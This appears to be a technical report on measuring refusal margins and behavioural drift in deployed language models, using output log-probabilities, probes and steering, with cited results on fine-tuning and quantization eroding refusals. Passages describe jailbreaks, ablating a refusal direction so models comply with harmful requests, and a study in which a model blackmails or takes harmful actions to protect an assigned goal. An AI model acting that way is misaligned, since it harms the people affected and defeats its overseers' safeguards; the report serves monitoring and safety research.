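# Measuring how close a deployed model's decisions are to flipping

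## What it means for a decision to be close to flipping

A decision margin is a number that shows how strongly a language model favors one behavior over another on a given input, such as refusing a request over complying with it. Most testing of deployed models measures only the behavior. A tester sends a fixed set of prompts, sorts the answers into categories and compares the totals with those of an earlier version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this the dominant approach, since it works for any model that a tester can query. This approach detects a change only after an answer has changed, and by then the margin may have been shrinking for months. Measuring the margin during that time might have given a warning.

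### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token i as

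P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit and T is a setting called the temperature. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability at T = 1, and its unit is the nat. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's gives the same number as subtracting their logits, because both probabilities share a denominator and it cancels.

The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so less likely tokens come up more often. Either way, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, so an early choice can affect everything after it. The model computes the logits from the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called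 activations.

A response may run to hundreds of tokens, but a refusal usually shows in the opening words, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training had changed the output probabilities of Llama and Gemma models mostly at the first few tokens. Researchers therefore often read the decision from the first token alone.

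### Decisions, margins and flips

In this report, a decision is a choice between distinct behaviors on a given input. A flip is a change in the decision on the same input after the model, its context or its running conditions have changed. The signed margin is positive while the model favors its current decision over the alternative, and the decision flips when the margin reaches zero.

The usual measure for refusals is the refusal margin, the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates it from the first token as log P − log(1 − P), where P is the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the log-probabilities of a complete refusal and a complete helpful answer.

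Suppose a model starts every refusal with one token and every compliant answer with another, and that it gives the refusing token a probability of 0.999 on a certain kind of harmful request. Over a series of updates, that probability falls to 0.9 and then to 0.6. After each stage, a tester runs 200 such prompts with greedy decoding.

| Probability of refusing | Refusal margin (nats) | Greedy refusals in 200 prompts |
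|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 200 |

Refusing remains the more probable option at every stage, so greedy decoding always picks it and the test result stays at 100%, even though the margin falls by 94%. Because the margin uses a logarithm, it also shows small losses near certainty. When the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, a change of less than one percentage point, the margin falls by 2.3 nats.

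The example is simplified because it gives all 200 prompts the same margin. In a real set the margins vary, and the prompts with the smallest margins would flip while the average was still well above zero. A tester could also have sampled answers instead of using greedy decoding, in which case the frequency of refusal would change gradually as the margin fell. In practice, the two methods give substantially different results. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples for each at a temperature of 2.0. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

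### What changes after deployment

Drift is cumulative change in a deployed model or its stored context. Some of it comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. They also tracked a refusal margin through the layers at the first generated position. In the safety-trained model, the margin ended positive. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher, and the margin never got above zero.

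Operators also quantize models, storing the weights with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "flips" to answers that switch between right and wrong after this kind of compression. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, while 5% or more of the answers could flip.

Users often don't learn of either kind of change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be stable. None of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes would give details. Such changes can affect behavior drastically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its own October tests of ChatGPT-5, run through the API, with another benchmark's results from August.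 Negative behaviors outnumbered positive ones roughly tenfold in August, and the ratio had reversed by October.

A model's decisions can also change as its context grows, even if its weights stay fixed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answers to the same question before and after it accumulated context, or p(y | x, ∅) with p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer and c the context. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift in its stated beliefs. Agents that save notes from past tasks carry such context into later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell by 45% once it worked with its accumulated memory, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

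The conditions under which a model runs can disturb its logits slightly, though this disturbance does not accumulate. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from an AI company, traces it to server load. The load determines how many requests the hardware processes together, which changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, so the logits differ slightly even at temperature 0. For most prompts this does not change the decision, but in *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and compliance at temperature 0 when only the random seed varied. Errors by the automated judge account for some of those flips.

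### When a change counts as a shift

With so much movement, someone has to say how much of it matters. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define a behavioral shift as a change in a metric that exceeds a chosen threshold. If B(Mₜ) is the value of the metric for version t of the model, a shift occurs at t when

‖B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)‖ > ε

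with ε chosen to suit the metric and the application. In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With ε at 10 percentage points, the step from 85 to 90 does not count and the step from 90 to 20 does.

Whether a step counts as a shift then depends on the choice of B. In the worked example, neither step counts at any threshold if B is the greedy refusal rate, but both count if B is the average refusal margin and the threshold is 1 nat, with shifts of 4.7 and 1.8 nats.

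Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual decisions flip. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized a reward model, which scores candidate responses so that a system can choose between them. Its accuracy changed by only 0.03 percentage points, but 119 of its 2,985 decisions flipped, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of individual requests whose outcome differs between two consecutive versions, which avoids this cancellation. This measure still counts only changed outcomes, so it does not register a decision whose margin has fallen from 6.9 to 0.4 if the outcome stayed the same.

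Comparing each version only with the one before it also misses gradual drift. If five updates each lower the refusal rate by 8 points, no single change exceeds a 10-point threshold, but the total drop is 40 points. Monitoring for drift therefore also requires comparing each version with a fixed reference version.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Three questions sound similar: whether the model has changed, which of its decisions are nearest to flipping now, and when a given decision will flip. A good answer to one may not help answer the others.

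Detecting that a model has changed is now cheap. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the prompt "x", request one token of output and record the returned log-probabilities. They average these over two periods and compare the difference between the averages with the differences produced by randomly reshuffling the same readings. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But the letter "x" has no bearing on whether the model will refuse a dangerous request, and an alarm doesn't show what changed, so the model may even have become safer.

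Finding the decisions nearest to flipping requires a margin for each prompt of interest. Dutta and colleagues measured the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best answer options and found that answers with a small gap were the most likely to change under quantization. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compares 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals and gives the condition for two leading tokens to trade places, which is that the margin between them must shrink by more than its original size. The number of decisions that flip under a small disturbance therefore depends on how many margins are close to zero. Even an unmodified model can have decisions with margins of 0.1 nats.

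Predicting when a decision will flip requires knowing which way its margin is moving and how fast, as well as how far it is from zero. In Almeida Felicio's measurements, compression pushed fragile margins up about as often as down, so a decision near zero was not necessarily moving toward it. Fine-tuning on new data can push many margins the same way, but at an uneven pace. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites work in which models under fine-tuning stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly. In one case, refusal dropped off within five training steps.

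"Close" has three meanings. Distance in margin units is the number of nats left before the margin reaches zero. Distance in noise units, or the normalized margin, is the margin divided by the noise scale. The noise scale is the standard deviation of the change in margin that a stated kind of disturbance causes. Distance in time is the number of tokens, turns or updates until the decision flips. A decision with a margin of 2.2 nats is 4.4 noise units from flipping if the noise scale is 0.5 nats, but only 1.1 if it is 2 nats. If every update reduces that margin by 0.2 nats, it reaches zero at the eleventh update, but if the next update reduces it by 3 nats, the decision flips immediately.

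### What one can measure, and what would make it a warning

Output measurements calculate the margin from the log-probabilities of the tokens or responses that represent each behavior. They require a provider that discloses log-probabilities; when Chauvin and colleagues checked the gateway OpenRouter, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. Activation measurements locate the model's internal state relative to a direction or boundary that separates the behaviors, so they require access to the model's internals, which outside users of a closed model lack. For instance, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) used a linear probe, a small classifier fitted to activations, to predict from the model's state at the first token of its reasoning whether the response would end in refusal. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.76 to 0.88, where chance is 0.5. Perturbation measurements deliberately disturb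 the model and record how readily the decision flips. Rewording prompts requires only query access, while adding noise to the weights requires a copy of them.

Any of these readings must pass two tests before it can serve as a warning. First, a small margin must predict a flip, so that the decisions with the least margin are the ones that flip when a disturbance arrives. Second, the margin must shrink before the flip, with enough lead (the time from the first alarm to the onset of the unwanted behavior) for someone to act. A reading can pass the first test and fail the second, because even if small margins identify the fragile decisions perfectly, a single large update could still move a large margin past zero between two measurements.

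Some evidence suggests that margins can change while answers stay the same. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on a low-precision method for running models, examined only test items that the original and two quantized configurations all answered correctly. Even on these items, quantization had narrowed the gap between the top two logits, but this doesn't show whether they would be the next to flip. Kaplan's experiment bears more directly on timing. He fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The internal readings moved steadily as the share grew, while the answers stayed level with those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. However, he compared separately fine-tuned models rather than following one model over time. With reasoning switched off, the answers also shifted steadily, so at least part of the internal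 readings' apparent lead came from testing the answers with reasoning on.

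## Measuring the margin from output probabilities

Anyone who can read a model's log-probabilities can measure a margin without access to its internals. The tester first chooses a set of prompts and defines which outputs count as each decision. For each prompt, the tester subtracts one decision's log-probability from the other's. The tester then reports the mean and spread of these differences across the prompts. But a model can refuse in thousands of different wordings, and the tester reads the probabilities of only a few.

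### The procedure

Every reading has to use the same prompts, including the system prompt and formatting, since a change of wording can move a margin by many nats. The set should also include prompts whose decisions are close to flipping, which may be a small minority. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in three wordings. Depending on the model, only 18 to 75 requests drew a refusal in some wordings and an answer in others.

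Many responses are neither plain refusals nor plain answers, so the tester needs a written rule for sorting them. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used four categories of refusal and five of compliance, including cases such as redirecting the user or complying with a disclaimer. The rule can change the results a lot. Gondil asked models to predict their own refusals, and first counted partial refusals as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points, because these models often decline one part of a request and help with another.

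To read the log-probability of a phrase, the tester appends it to the prompt, runs the model once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given all the tokens before it. If several token sequences spell the same phrase, the tester adds their probabilities before taking the logarithm. Habibi and colleagues did this for "I can't", which has two sequences because the apostrophe can be either of two characters. Identical requests can return slightly different log-probabilities, so the tester should also repeat each reading and average the results.

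The mean margin over prompts can rise even when some decisions flip. Suppose 90 prompts have a refusal margin of 6 nats and 10 have a margin of 0.3, for a mean of 5.43. If an update moves the first group to 6.2 and the second to −0.5, the mean rises to 5.53, but ten decisions flip. A report should therefore include the lowest margins, or the share of prompts below some small value. A reader also can't convert a mean margin into a refusal rate. Two prompts with margins of 6 and −1 have a mean margin of 2.5, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 92%, but their average refusal probability is only 63%.

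### Four ways to read the margin

The four main readouts differ in which tokens they compare and where in the answer they compare them. In the formulas, z is a logit and p is a probability.

| Readout | Formula | Where it reads |
|---|---|---|
| First-token gap | z(top refusal token) − z(top compliance token) | First position of the answer |
| Whole response | log p(refusal \| prompt) − log p(helpful answer \| prompt) | Every token of two fixed texts |
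| Forced choice | z(label of option 1) − z(label of option 2) | One answer token after a question |
| Word list | mean z(refusal words) − mean z(compliance words) | Every position as the model writes |

The first-token gap takes the least compute to measure, since it needs one run of the model and no generated text. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) found that alignment training widens this gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of toxic prompts across three model families. The measure's weakness is that the same token can begin either a refusal or a compliant answer, as "I" does in "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to".

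Comparing whole responses avoids this ambiguity. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* calls the result the refusal preference margin and derives how a training step moves it. Let ḡ be the gradient of the loss on the training batch, g′ the gradient of the loss on the refusal, and g the gradient of the loss on the helpful answer. A small step of size η then changes the margin by about

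Δm ≈ η ⟨g′ − g, ḡ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large and positive when two gradients point the same way. The margin rises if the batch pulls the model toward the refusal more than toward the helpful answer. The paper uses this to explain why training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that look risky. A developer could in principle compute the same quantity before applying an update, to see which prompts it would push toward zero, although the approximation fails for large steps.

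The whole-response margin favors shorter responses. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.5, a refusal of 7 tokens scores −3.5 and a helpful answer of 200 tokens scores −100. The margin is then 96.5 nats in favor of refusing, even if the model would help. Dividing each score by its number of tokens reduces the problem, but the margin still compares only one refusal and one answer out of many. Its sign is therefore a poor predictor of the decision, and changes in the margin between versions are more informative.

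A forced-choice question describes two outcomes, labels them A and B, and asks for one letter. The two labels cover all the permitted answers, so the margin m converts into a probability, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). Models tend to favor particular letters and positions, so the tester has to swap the options and average the results. The more serious limitation is that a model's answer to a question about a choice may differ from what it does when the choice comes up.

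The word-list margin can be measured at every position as the model writes. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) use one list of words typical of refusing and one of words typical of complying. At each position, they average the ten highest scores in each list and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average. Their margin is therefore positive for compliance, the opposite of the table's convention. Its value depends on which words are in the lists, and the same value can mean different things on different models, so they calibrate it against reference sets of harmful and harmless prompts.

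### How well a phrase stands in for refusal

Habibi and colleagues tested the simplest proxy, the log-probability of "I can't", on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They generated complete responses to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had a language model and human reviewers label the responses under the same rules. Llama refused 32% of the prompts and answered 37.3% of the harmful ones. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals.

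However, the proxy reached an AUROC of only 0.764 when used to separate refusals from other answers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and a random score has 0.5, so this proxy put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. This is compatible with the coverage figure because coverage concerns only prompts that the model refused, while AUROC also depends on how high the phrase scores on prompts that the model answered. The proxy also doesn't subtract the log-probability of complying, so a low value may only mean that the model's probability is spread over many openings.

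The absolute values were also strange. Habibi and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of the phrase from internal features. The cut-offs that best separated refusals from other answers lay between −25.7 and −28.2 nats, which correspond to probabilities below one in a hundred billion. Habibi and colleagues attribute these cut-offs to low log-probabilities even on prompts that the model refuses, but a phrase that opens most refusals ought to be fairly likely when the model is about to refuse. The prompt format for scoring may have differed from the format for generating answers. A tester can catch such a mismatch by checking that the phrase scores high on prompts where the model has just produced it.

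The log-probability of a fixed refusal sentence can also differ greatly between prompts even when no refusal appears in the output. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmless instructions to make a model more inclined to refuse them. On 658 of the rewritten prompts, a detector that searches for common refusal phrases still found no refusal. They then compared the log-probability of "I can't fulfill that request." after the original and rewritten versions of each prompt.

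| Text scored | Original prompt (nats) | Rewritten prompt (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, "I" | −11.6 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| "I can't" | −22.3 | −5.9 | +16.4 |
| Whole sentence | −24.5 | −8.4 | +16.1 |

A difference of 16.1 nats makes the sentence about ten million times more probable, and the probability rose in 99.7% of the pairs. Nearly all of the increase came from the first few tokens, so scoring the rest of the sentence added little. But the test compares two wordings on one model, not one model before and after drift, so it can't show that a refusal margin would change before behavior does in a deployed system. The increase was also expected, because Wang and colleagues had searched for rewrites that made this exact sentence more probable.

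In the same paper, Wang and colleagues compared the score with visible refusals. They chose four rewrites of each of 100 instructions, at four levels of refusal probability, and counted how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at each level. As the average log-probability per token of the refusal sentence rose from −1.19 to −0.89, −0.58 and −0.26, the refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%. The 658 prompts without a visible refusal averaged −3.5 per token in their original wording and −1.2 when rewritten. Counting refusals therefore reveals almost nothing across most of this range. Averages over groups are also less noisy than individual scores, which may be why the refusal rates follow the sentence's log-probability so closely while the score for "I can't" ranks single prompts only moderately well.

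### Decisions that form after the first token

The margin at the start of an answer can favor a different decision from the one the model makes. Park and colleagues collected 720 answers from four open models to harmful requests inside three kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). In 40% of the failed jailbreaks, the word-list margin favored compliance before the first token but favored refusal on average over the answer. The same reversal occurred in only 7.7% of the successful jailbreaks.

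Measuring the margin over a few output tokens separates successful from failed jailbreaks better. The average margin over the first five tokens had an AUROC of 0.771, and the position at which the margin first favored refusal had an AUROC of 0.784. A classifier trained on 13 features of the margin's path reached 0.826, so these two measures leave some information unused. On one harmful question to Mistral, the margin first favored refusal at token 5 in a jailbreak that failed and at token 42 in one that succeeded. The second case shows that a brief crossing late in an answer need not change the outcome. Park and colleagues also found that the readout agreed with refusal directions in the models' internal activations in 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack. The fixed word lists worked less well on one model.

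Reasoning models make the timing problem worse. Such a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its first token may be the start of a sentence like "Okay, the user wants", whichever decision it goes on to make. A first-token gap then compares two tokens that are both unlikely at that position. The probability of refusing depends on all the reasoning the model might produce:

P(refuse | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(refuse | x, r)

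where x is the prompt and r is one possible reasoning text. Nobody can add up every r, but a tester can sample some of them, read the margin where the final answer begins after each, and average the resulting probabilities. Reading only one sample is risky. If half of the reasoning texts lead to a margin of 6 and half to −6, every single reading looks decisive although the decision is a coin toss.

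An early readout has some value in this case, because the probe in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* could often predict the eventual refusal at the first reasoning token. But the reasoning still determines many decisions.

### Weighing an assigned goal against a harm

Developers also worry about whether an agent will do harm when that is the only way to protect its assigned goal, for instance by blackmailing an executive who plans to replace it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) measured a margin for such conflicts in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, which gave 252 conflicts. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms from leaking a meeting schedule to canceling an emergency dispatch.

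For each conflict they posed a forced choice and computed

d = z(label for doing the harm) − z(label for refusing and losing the goal)

averaged over five wordings of the question and both orders of the options. A positive d favors the harm. Separately, they had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and fitted each set of comparisons to a single scale. A formula with one slope for the importance of the goal and one for the severity of the harm,

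d ≈ α + β₁ · importance − β₂ · severity

explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that they had held out of the fit. Importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Giving an agent a more important goal therefore tends to move it toward harm by a similar amount whatever the harm is, although nearly half of the variation remains unexplained.

The next question is whether the margin predicts what the model does. In one test, the model first gave its one-letter answer and then had to act by issuing a tool call, a structured command to outside software. Jaipersaud and Creager also inserted each answer into the transcript themselves, so that they could see what followed even a choice the model would rarely make. After the harmful letter, the model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, and after the refusing letter about 3% of the time. The probability of a harmful action was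 then approximately

0.034 + 0.947 · σ(d / 0.7)

where 0.7 is the sampling temperature. A margin of −2 gives a probability of about 9%, a margin of 0 gives 51% and a margin of 2 gives 93%. This is close agreement, but the test favors it, because the model acts immediately after its own stated choice.

The agreement weakens in more realistic situations. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and asked for the same one-letter answer. The new margin was about −7.53 + 1.10 · d, where d is the original margin, so the scenarios moved the model toward refusal by a roughly constant amount. A conflict needed an original margin of nearly 7 before the model favored the harm in the scenario. The conflicts partly kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The short question can therefore help find the riskiest conflicts, but a margin of zero on it does not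 mark the point where the model's decision flips in a scenario.

The answer format also changed the results. On the same scenarios, the model's probability of choosing the harmful option was 37.5% when it answered with one letter. It chose the harmful option in 47.8% of free-text answers and 73.8% of tool calls. A tester who relied on the one-letter margin would have underestimated the rate of harmful tool calls by about half.

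Jaipersaud and Creager then built three simulated mailboxes in which the model worked over several turns, with 1,880 runs in each. The model ended with the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option, in 25.4% when it had to infer the option, and in 2.8% when it also had to find the facts by reading the mail. The last figure looks reassuring, but 84% of those runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. Among the runs that did reach one or the other, roughly one in six was harmful. (A manual check of 30 runs agreed with the automated labels in 25.)

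The forced-choice margin is thus a good predictor of an action that follows directly from the question, and a rough guide to which conflicts are dangerous within a story. It does not give the harm rate in an open-ended agent setting, because that rate ranged from 2.8% to 73.8% over the same 94 conflicts, depending on how the model encountered them. An agent's harm rate could also rise because the agent got better at finding the relevant messages, even if its preference stayed the same.

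### What outsiders can read

Most of these readouts need more than a commercial API returns. Chauvin and colleagues found that providers that disclose log-probabilities do so for only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position. This rules out the word-list margin, which needs the scores of many specific words, and the whole-response margin, which needs the probability of text that the model did not write. The first-token gap and the forced choice can still be used. If a model refuses so confidently that no compliance token is listed, the tester knows only that the missing token is no more probable than the last one listed, which gives a lower bound on the margin. When the decision is close to flipping, both tokens are listed and the margin can be calculated exactly.

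The one-token tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues uses the same lists to detect any change in the model. Its test statistic is the average absolute difference, over n tokens, between each token's mean log-probability ā in one period and in another:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

The method distinguished 290 slightly altered copies of five models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915. A test built on algebra questions scored 0.878 and one that compared samples of text scored 0.670, and each cost more than 100 times as much. The method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but it does less well with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, because one LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

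Even if the tester replaced the neutral prompt "x" with a dangerous request, S would not show whether a decision is nearer its threshold, because taking absolute values discards the direction of every change. The tester would also have to keep the sign of each change and compare the tokens that represent each decision.

Without log-probabilities, an outsider can still learn something from prompts whose two leading tokens are nearly tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call them border inputs. If the two logits differ by Δ, the first token has a probability of p = σ(Δ/T) at temperature T. A small shift δ in the difference changes p by about p(1 − p)δ/T, while the random variation of a single draw is √(p(1 − p)). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

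√(p(1 − p)) · δ/T

At an exact tie this equals δ/(2T), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks so fast that the ratio goes to zero. So at low temperature, a tiny change in the model visibly alters the answers to an input near a tie, while a prompt with a clear favorite still returns the same token.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial APIs this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Tracking the inputs afterward costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that see only output text. But the method can't track a refusal with a large margin, because that prompt is far from a tie. Sampling at a higher temperature gives an elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces the behavior, but if that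 chance is one in a thousand, the tester needs thousands of samples to see it change.

### Asking the model

An outsider without access to log-probabilities can also ask the model whether it would refuse. Gondil had each model predict whether it would refuse a request and rate its confidence from 1 to 5, then gave it the request in a fresh conversation. Overall prediction accuracy was 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's errors were mostly predictions of refusals that did not happen.

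Accuracy was much lower on requests whose wordings drew mixed decisions, between 55.6% and 78.8% depending on the model and which way the request leaned. These are the decisions that a margin is supposed to identify. Gondil also reports that almost no requests drew refusals 40% to 60% of the time, and concludes that models are rarely undecided. The design can't support that conclusion, because with one response to each of three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

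Confidence ratings helped with only some models. When Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating, which it did for 85% of requests, it was right 98.3% of the time. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at that rating, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors had the highest rating. A five-step rating would also be too coarse to show much of a gradual decline. Gondil tested each model at a single point in time, so it is unknown whether a model's predictions of its behavior stay accurate as that behavior drifts.

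### Whether the readings come from the same model

A series of margins is useful only if the tester knows which model produced each reading. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models from others. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in the published safety evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of 13 providers, found the same.

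A model's name may not identify its version. All nine companies offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of the model. Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the random seed reduces variation within one version but does not prevent the version from changing. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing.

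A service's behavior can also change while the weights stay fixed. Abraham and Bucknall list changes to system prompts, safety classifiers and the rules that route requests between models. If a separate classifier blocks a request, the user gets a refusal whatever the model's own margin is. The 13-provider audit also probed services directly and examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing. A margin between refusing and complying would not capture these responses. Behavior varied during the audit's 30 days of repeated tests, and the cause could not be traced from the available documentation.

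An outside tester can help detect changes to the model by recording the most specific version name available with every reading and running an inexpensive change test alongside the margin measurement. If the margin falls on the same day the test flags a change, the provider has probably replaced or reconfigured the model, and the earlier readings describe a different system.

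## Measuring distance from internal activations

A tester who runs a copy of the model knows which version produced each reading, and can read the model's activations as well as its output. Each activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. If refused prompts tend to lie in one region and answered prompts in another, a new prompt's position shows which group it resembles and how closely. However, this distance is not measured in nats, and its zero may not be where the decision flips.

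### Building a direction from contrasting examples

The simplest method is the difference of means. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used it to find a direction for refusal:

1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Record the activation at one layer and one token position, somewhere in the fixed template text between the instruction and the reply.
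2. Average the harmful activations to get μ₁ and the harmless ones to get μ₀.
3. Subtract to get r = μ₁ − μ₀, and divide r by its length to get the unit direction r̂.
4. Repeat this for every layer and position. Keep the direction that changes refusal most effectively on a separate set of instructions while disturbing other behavior least.

The projection of an activation h is then a single number, its component along the direction:

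p = r̂ · h

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the mean activation is (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The two means project to 4.8 and −0.2, with a midpoint of 2.3, so the new prompt lies 0.3 units on the harmless side of the midpoint.

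### Fitting a probe

A linear probe finds its direction by training instead of averaging. The usual method, logistic regression, looks for weights w and an offset b that bring σ(w · h + b) as close as possible to the labels, which are 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. The boundary is the set of points where w · h + b = 0, and the signed distance to it is

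d = (w · h + b) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose training gives w = (4, 3) and b = −10. The prompt at (2, 1) then scores 8 + 3 − 10 = 1, and its distance is 1/5 = 0.2 units on the harmful side. Both methods put the two group means on the correct sides, but they disagree about this prompt.

The model reaches its decision by passing the activation through the remaining layers, without comparing it with the w and b of either boundary. The probe's boundary depends on which examples the tester chose, how the tester labeled them and how strong the penalty was. If the labels mark harmful and harmless prompts, the probe separates those two groups even if the model answers half of the harmful prompts. To learn where the decision flips, the tester has to record how often the model refuses at each distance from the boundary.

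Even high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe reads. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that a probe measures only whether information is available in the activations. A probe can also miss information that the model does use. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments by Nadaf in which adding a vector to the activations steered the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, even though three methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to read the answer there.

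### Testing for a causal link

Steering tests whether a direction affects behavior. The tester changes activations while the model runs, either by adding a multiple λ of the direction or by removing the component along it:

adding: h′ = h + λr̂

removing: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

In the example, removal turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero. In 13 open models, removing the refusal direction at every layer and position made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

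Steering can show that a direction has an effect, but other directions may have the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as refusals for safety reasons and refusals of underspecified requests. The directions were geometrically distinct, yet steering along them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A tester who tracks one refusal direction may therefore miss a change along another. Steering may also move activations further than ordinary prompts ever do, so it does not show how much of the normal variation in refusal a direction explains.

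### The Assistant Axis

A persona direction separates one character or trait from another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one that measures how far a model has moved from its default character as a helpful assistant. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan.

For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. They then averaged the activations over all tokens of the responses that played the role, which gave a vector for that role. They also collected 1,200 responses to the same questions from the model in its default character. At every layer, the axis is

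a = μ(default) − mean of μ(role) over all fully played roles

so a high projection means that the model is close to its default character.

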